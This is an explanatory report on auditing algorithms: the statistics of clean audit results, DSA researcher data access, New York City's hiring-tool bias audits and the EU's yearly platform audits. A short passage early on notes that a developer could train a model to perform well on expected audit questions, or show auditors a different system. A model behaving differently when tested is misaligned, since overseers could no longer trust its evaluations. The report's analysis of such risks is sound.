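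The technical route is the least mature. An auditor could reconstruct part of a model from outputs that look harmless, such as the weights multiplied by the activations, so someone would have to decide which requests are safe. If the developer decides, it can refuse whatever might embarrass it, so Casper and colleagues suggest requiring developers to take their objections to an adjudicator. They also expect developers to limit access unless a law requires them to grant it. Illinois has since addressed auditors' access in its law on the most advanced AI developers.

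### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the system failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower at higher failure rates. The auditor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of trials.

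The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But with a limit of 0.1%, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting the audit. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the 385 lighter-skinned men, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.8%.

The limit also holds only for cases like those the auditor sampled. Suppose the 300 trials used CVs drawn at random from a company's past applicants for office jobs. The auditor could conclude nothing definite about applicants for warehouse jobs. If only 15 of the 300 CVs came from people over 60, the limit for that group would be about 18%. Hostile users are a harder problem because they search for inputs that cause failures, so their inputs don't resemble a random sample. The trials must also be independent. An auditor who asks the same question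 in 300 slightly different ways learns much less than one who runs 300 independent trials.

Repeated testing can also mislead. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the 300-trial test. A company that commissioned 14 such tests of that system would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Cen and Alur add that an auditor who reuses the same data for several audits loses the usual statistical guarantees.

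They also explain why the auditor's starting assumption matters. An auditor who presumes that the system complies will report a breach only if the evidence proves one. This gives the auditee a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves a breach. Failing to prove a breach also doesn't show that the system complies. The calculation above starts from the opposite assumption, that the system fails too often, and tests whether the trials are enough to reject it. The auditee then has a reason to supply more data. A certificate states that the system complies, so it seems to require this second approach.

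### Whether the auditor saw the real system

These calculations assume that the auditor tested the system the public uses. The auditee could instead provide a newer version, or add a stricter filter to the auditor's account. It could also train the model to do well on questions it expects the auditor to ask. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Even an honest developer may update the product a week after the audit.

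The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor has queried the deployed system. Cen and Alur describe the match as guaranteed, but elsewhere they list checking this condition as a problem for future research. An auditor can partly check it by buying the product anonymously and comparing its answers with those from the official test. An auditor on the developer's premises could also check that the tested model file is identical to the one on the live servers, though this would miss differences in the filters and instructions around the model.

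In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe using fake accounts to record everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to a user's device during the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election. They then requested the same posts through the official tools that TikTok and Instagram's owner, Meta, offer researchers. Meta's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers, which alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts that the fake accounts had received. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

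The tools also omitted much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The fields missing from the two platforms' tools included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's visibility. A researcher who relied on the official data would therefore learn more about how people use the platforms than about how the platforms treat posts. Bekavac and Palmieri could discover these omissions only because they had collected their own data independently of the companies.

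### Legal protection for outside auditors

Whether outsiders may legally collect such data depends on where they are. In the US, the main worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. One of Sandvig's collaborators received legal advice in 2014 that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Act. Courts have since reduced the risk. In 2020, a federal judge held in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in a different case a year later. Urman and colleagues (2024) note that courts have also accepted traditional audit studies with human testers as legal.

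Companies can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to do either to people who study their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. It suggests that an independent body could decide who qualifies, to stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers. A voluntary promise would bind only the companies that made it, and a company with problems to hide would have less reason to make one.

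The EU has gone further and created a legal right to data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. They must undergo yearly independent audits and give data to qualified researchers who study "systemic risks" such as illegal content or threats to elections. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The right doesn't cover smaller services, so it doesn't help someone who wants to audit a hiring tool or a bank's credit model.

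The DSA distinguishes between data that anyone can see on the platform and data that the company keeps private. The rule on public data has applied since 2023 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). Researchers who want private data must meet stricter conditions and apply through a national regulator, a procedure that became fully available only in October 2025.

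On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, which the law journal eucrim describes as the first decision to find a company in breach of the DSA. A third of the fine was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. According to Marsh and Seiling, X had no procedure for assessing applications during the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees assessed applications part-time, and X steered rejected researchers towards paid access, although anyone could buy the same data for $5,000 a month.

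In the decision, the Commission also concluded that researchers who want public data don't have to belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that platforms can't make cost a barrier. In its view, platforms also can't use their terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data, and researchers don't need permission first, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

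Researchers have also gone to court. In 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, obtained an injunction against X in Berlin. The court lifted it after a hearing, but *Data access for researchers* (heise online) reports that the judges accepted that the group could invoke the DSA. The group went back to court before the Hungarian election of April 2026. On 17 February, a Berlin court ordered X to provide its public data until the end of June, with no limit on quantity (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the order took effect immediately. Peers cautions that the EU's courts haven't decided whether private parties can enforce the DSA in this way.

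X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting researchers from scraping public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months from mid-July to make these changes, after which an independent auditor will assess them. A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, and the Commission accepted it only after clarifying what X must do. X is still contesting the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support its challenge.

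Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to remove a contractual ban and could still block scrapers by technical means. They are also concerned that X could pass an independent audit of its application form, fees and new terms of service while supplying data as incomplete as Meta's and TikTok's. They recommend that the auditor compare the data X supplies with what its users see on their screens.

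## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, which compare a tool's outcomes across demographic groups, and to publish the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, but after two rounds of public comment and two delays, employers didn't have to comply until July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law didn't give outsiders a right to data about hiring software, but because the audit reports are supposed to be public, outsiders can check the employers and the auditors, and several research groups have done so.

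### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI if it issues a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

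The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The rules therefore cover a CV-scoring program at a company that interviews only the highest scorers, but not at one where recruiters give equal weight to the score, the cover letter and a phone call. A computer must also have chosen, at least in part, the tool's inputs and their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, point out that this leaves out a formula whose weights someone set by hand, even if they meant it to discriminate.

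The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women, but need not compare them by age or disability. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, although the employer can pay for the audit.

The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer doesn't have to send it to the city. The employer must give candidates who live in New York at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and must let them find out which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice can be posted on the employer's website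 and must explain how to request a different selection process. The employer doesn't have to offer one, though people often call this a right to opt out.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they say the law doesn't make clear whether the daily fine applies per tool, per applicant or per vacancy.

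Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the audit can't support a certificate of fairness. In one example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and three quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of the Asian women do. An employer who published those figures would have done what the law requires and could keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws, enforced by other agencies, would still apply.

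### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8.

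Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example is exactly at that threshold, and would fall below it if one fewer woman advanced. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and an employer with a higher one can still be sued. Local Law 144 uses the same formula but doesn't adopt the 0.8 threshold.

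The ratio can also be misleading in small samples. With 100 people in each group, a tool that treated men and women identically would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six. An auditor would need roughly 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 50% and 40%, using the usual 5% significance test. With 100 in each, the chance is less than a third. The city's rules don't require auditors to report a margin of error. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

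Missing information adds a separate uncertainty. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. The law requires the auditor to report their number but leaves them out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of selection rates that such applicants make possible. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). If all 20 are women, the women's rate is 40 out of 120 (33%) if none of the 20 advanced and 60 out of 120 (50%) if all of them did. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

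For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33, but the audited ratio would still be 1.0.

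### How many employers published an audit?

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages, and the researchers found two reports only after writing to employers. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only to people who have applied.

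The roughly 95% of these employers with no published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one and have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might also have an audit that it has kept private or posted where applicants don't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

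Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or a rejected applicant bring a case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined were that low. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This is what one would expect if employers suppressed unfavourable audits, though it doesn't prove that they do.

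### What the published audits contained

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies. For 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024, although some employers may have stopped using the tool.

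In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is a much higher share than nine ratios in 386, partly because an audit can contain as many as 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations) and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is low. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The other sets followed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because many of the groups are small and each is compared with whichever group did best.

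Many reports were also incomplete or wrong. No ratio should exceed 1, since each group is supposed to be compared with the most-selected group, but 54% of the audits contained a higher ratio because the auditor had used a different group for comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the legally required date when the employer began using the tool. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for, though the law doesn't require that information.

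The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exception, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the exception because it can exclude people whom the law should protect. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits. But a ratio for 17 people is hardly informative, as the city's own example shows. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio if the auditor has followed the rules.

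Missing personal details were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever a report gave the number of unknown applicants. Allowing for the possibility that all of them belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The researchers consider this unlikely, so they also calculated bounds assuming that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the earlier example, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lower bound would be 0.73 instead of 0.67. With this assumption, 28% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. These percentages show how often the audits fail to rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how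 many tools break it.

About three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and the rules allow an auditor to pool such data from several employers. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women, while the tenth advances 50 men and only 20 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.94, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.4.

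Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's hiring tools, and these reports appeared to share some results. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't establish why the results matched. Data from several employers may have been pooled, which could be legal.

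Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules permit if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rules require the summary to explain how the auditor obtained the test data, but they don't specify what the data should look like. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores instead of the tool, so the resulting ratios contained no information about the tool. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

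Some companies nevertheless made strong claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic details for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

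### The auditors' experience

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. The auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law binds only the employer, because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. But the vendor usually maintains the model, so an auditor hired by the employer may have no direct access to the software or its training data. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law sets rules on auditors' independence but doesn't require them to have a licence or qualification.

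The interviewees' work depended on decisions made while the city was writing its rules. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. They also examined 46 public comments from January 2023 and found that the main disputes were over which tools to cover and how independent the auditors had to be. After that consultation, the department expanded the part of the definition on what counts as machine learning or AI. But whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision still depends on how the employer uses it.

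The rules define the ratio precisely but leave most other things vague. Cen and Alur note that the auditor must decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The data doesn't have to be recent or come from New York, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some audits used data from elsewhere, judging by the mix of applicants. They also warn that auditors depend on figures supplied by the company they are auditing. To discourage false reporting, they propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running the software alongside the developer and the auditor. The criterion audit of Lam and colleagues would at least add checks on how the company manages bias, which the city doesn't require.

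### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of these test calls, and they never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a company whose business includes these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

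The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise. It had found the 32 companies through publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so its review could not identify employers that had published nothing.

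The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, and more thorough reviews, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

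This reply isn't very convincing, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misdirected. Rejected applicants also rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Unless the department looks for violations itself, it will mostly hear about the visible ones.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The statute allows the city to go to court over violations and does not require a complaint first, but it creates no special inspection powers. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale on the department's wider work.

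The department's approach has since changed. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare for more aggressive enforcement.

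### Failures of design and of enforcement

More staff could solve some of these problems, but others would remain even if the department handled every complaint and read every report. The remedies below come mainly from Wright and colleagues, Gerchick and colleagues, and the Comptroller.

| Problem | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints don't reach the department | Enforcement | Route calls correctly and train staff |
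| Reports omit required dates or calculate ratios wrongly | Enforcement | Check each report against the rules |
| Employers keep audits private | Both | Require employers to file every audit with the city |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Mostly design | Define covered tools by their purpose |
| Test data has no connection to the tool | Mostly design | Set standards for test data |
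| Pooled data hides an employer's results | Design | Explain the pooling and use realistic cut-offs |
| Many applicants' sex or race is unknown | Design | Publish upper and lower bounds |
| A tool with very unequal results stays in use | Design | Set a minimum ratio |

An employer that uses a covered tool and keeps its audit private is breaking the law, so unpublished audits are partly a failure of enforcement. But employers also have a reason to keep audits private, because a published audit can be used against them in court and no federal rule protects those who publish. Stricter enforcement would work only if hiding an audit cost employers more than the lawsuit that publishing it might bring. A central register would help the department see which employers had stopped filing, but not which had never filed.

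The most contentious remedy is a minimum impact ratio, which would give the audit a pass mark it now lacks. Wright and colleagues favour one even if the number is arbitrary, since companies already treat 0.8 as a target. But an audit can include up to 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so a fair tool could fail by chance. A vendor could also get an unfair tool to pass by choosing favourable data. A workable minimum would therefore need rules on sample size and missing data, which would be harder to write than the minimum itself.

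The law has had some effect even though it sets no minimum. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools despite the lack of enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off is unknown, because the law doesn't require employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

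## What do the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms cover?

Auditors of the largest online platforms in the EU must decide whether a company complies with dozens of legal duties, many of which the law defines only loosely. New York's auditors, by contrast, calculate one precisely defined ratio and don't judge whether it is acceptable. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the EU audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for conducting them. By December 2026, companies had published two rounds of reports and part of a third.

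### Who pays for the audit and what it covers

The audits are required only for services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, and *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) puts its EU users at 159 million. A newly designated service's first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. The first report on ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about December 2027, and the company will then have three months to publish it.

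The company chooses the auditor and must itself check that the auditor is independent and competent. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have advised the company on the matters under audit, but the firm that audits the company's accounts may also do this audit. The company must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. On paper, this is far more access than New York's auditors can demand from a software vendor.

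The audit covers all the duties in the DSA's chapter on due diligence, as well as any voluntary code of conduct that the company has signed under the Act. Some duties are simple, such as publishing a contact address. Others include handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements, keeping a public archive of them, and offering recommendations that aren't based on a personal profile. The broadest duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to human rights, public health and children, according to Peers.

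### How the auditor reaches an opinion

Before testing anything, the auditor estimates how likely it is to reach a wrong conclusion about each duty. The estimate depends on three risks. Inherent risk comes from the service itself. For example, a marketplace is more likely to be used to sell unsafe toys than an encyclopedia is. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The auditor needs more evidence if the service is risky or the company's checks are weak.

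An auditor can test either the company's checks or the outcomes. For example, platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about content those people reported. To test the checks, an auditor might find out whether the platform has an alarm for overdue replies and whether it works. To test the outcomes, the auditor would sample reports and see when the replies went out. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors combined these approaches differently from one service to another, and didn't always disclose which they had used. At the fashion retailer Zalando, the company's checks were never good enough to support an opinion on their own. KPMG has an interest in the subject, since it audits TikTok.

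For recommendation and advertising systems, the regulation's binding articles require only an analysis of the available information, such as records and logs. The auditor has to test the algorithm itself only when there are "reasonable doubts" about the company's information, or when the auditor considers a test necessary. The preamble, which is not binding, states that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests. An auditor could reproduce the company's accuracy figures, run the system in a simulated environment or scrape the live platform. An auditor who samples a personalised feed must take account of how it differs between groups of users.

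The auditor must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, so a limited review isn't enough. There are three possible conclusions on each duty:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company uses to measure its own compliance.
- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

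An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The report also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. This measure is crude, because a company that misses one deadline can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half the law. If a service had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would avoid a negative overall opinion only about one time in 22. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true odds are probably better.

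### One duty from evidence to reply

Article 34 requires a company to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A video platform might need to do a new assessment before adding an AI chatbot that children could use, for example.

The auditor would start with the platform's risk assessment, including any confidential parts, then read the supporting documents and question the staff. The auditor must examine how the platform estimated the likelihood and severity of each risk, what information it used, and whether it considered differences between countries and languages. The auditor must also check whether the platform tested its assumptions with the people most affected, who here would include children. If the platform has a rule against launching a feature before assessing it, the auditor must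 test whether that rule works. The auditor would need to test the chatbot itself only if they had doubts or thought it worthwhile.

The regulation requires auditors to check whether a company's risk assessment was appropriate as well as how the company did it, but most auditors seem to have concentrated on procedure. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of the first round and gives YouTube as an example. YouTube's auditor, the accounting firm EY, inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but doesn't appear to have estimated any risks itself. A video platform could pass an audit like that with a well-documented procedure that badly underestimated the danger to children.

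In the 2025 reports, auditors gave 32% of services a positive conclusion on the central duty to assess risks, 45% a positive conclusion with comments and 5% a negative one. They reached no conclusion for the other 18%. According to KPMG, auditors emphasised that companies should document their assessments of new features more formally. The video platform might therefore get a positive conclusion with comments and a recommendation to record why it considered the chatbot unlikely to encourage self-harm.

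The platform would then have one month to adopt an "audit implementation report", which sets out how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures for fixing a breach. Some comments require no response. X's 2025 auditor gave a positive conclusion with comments on the duty to inform users about out-of-court dispute bodies, and X (2025) replied that it had no measures to take because the auditor hadn't recommended any.

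### Results of the first rounds

The largest accounting firms audited most of the social media platforms in the first round. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting instead. The table uses KPMG's figures for all types of service.

| | Reports of late 2024 | Reports of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
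| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative conclusions nearly halved. On the duties specific to recommendation systems, it fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. These duties are fairly narrow. They require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer an option without profiling, but don't limit what it recommends. Other results got worse. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform decided and how they could challenge the decision.

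It is hard to tell how much the companies themselves improved, because four services were new in 2025 and the percentages for single duties leave out cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025, perhaps partly because of how the conclusions were counted. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a failure on one point could count several times.

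Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. In one report that was already public, the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only a regulator or a court can make Pornhub change.

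### What the auditors left out

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. Both groups included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, protect minors and give researchers access to public data. EY said this was because the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant evidence that EY hadn't seen.

The regulation lets an auditor explain why it couldn't reach a conclusion, but Holznagel points out that Article 37 doesn't exempt duties under investigation. EY also acknowledged that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully, so EY lacked only the Commission's evidence, as does any auditor whose client is under investigation. At X, FTI audited the risk assessment despite an open investigation and reported no evidence that X had carried it out in a "robust and effective way".

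The practice continued in the second round. The three services with the highest share of duties without a conclusion were Zalando, whose auditor cited insufficient evidence, and Facebook and Instagram, where the main reason was investigations. As a result, the audits often give readers the least information about the duties that most concern the regulator.

Auditors also limited the assurance they gave on algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, because algorithms may not work as intended and may reflect their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel objects that these risks are reasons to examine an algorithm. EY did compare the code of YouTube's recommendation system with the company's public description of it. This could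 show whether the description was accurate, but not whether the system led teenagers towards harmful videos.

### Comparison with the Commission's findings

One way to check the auditors' work is to compare it with the Commission's decisions. If an auditor gives a positive conclusion on a duty and the Commission later finds a breach of that duty in the same period, the auditor probably missed something. By July 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA: X, Temu and AliExpress.

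DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes FTI's first audit of X as unusually critical, including on duties the Commission was investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO rather than work towards FTI's recommendations. BDO's report for X (2025), which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, contained no negative conclusion on any duty, according to KPMG. Yet the Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to use.

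BDO didn't report a breach of these duties, though it may have declined to reach a conclusion instead of clearing X. It still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations. This is odd, since the regulation allows such an opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion, also because of the number of ongoing investigations.

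The AliExpress case concerns systemic risk. In July 2026, the Commission fined the marketplace €550 million for conduct that lasted until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. The Commission found that the company had underestimated the number of illegal products on its site because it relied on a single measure that captured only part of its moderation (Ernicke, 2026, *EU verhängt Millionenstrafe gegen AliExpress*). The regulation requires auditors to ask how a company estimated each risk and what information it used, so even a purely procedural audit could have caught this.

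AliExpress received a negative overall opinion in 2025, but 18 other services did too, so the opinion gave little warning that the Commission would later find its work on risks inadequate. Conclusions on individual duties would be more informative, but KPMG doesn't name the services that received negative ones. That year, auditors issued only one negative conclusion on the central duty to assess risks and two on the duty to reduce them. If AliExpress received none of these, its auditor either approved the work or reached no conclusion.

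The Commission fined Temu €200 million for similar breaches, but that decision can't be compared with an audit because the company had published no audit report by early December 2025. Its deadline probably hadn't passed by then.

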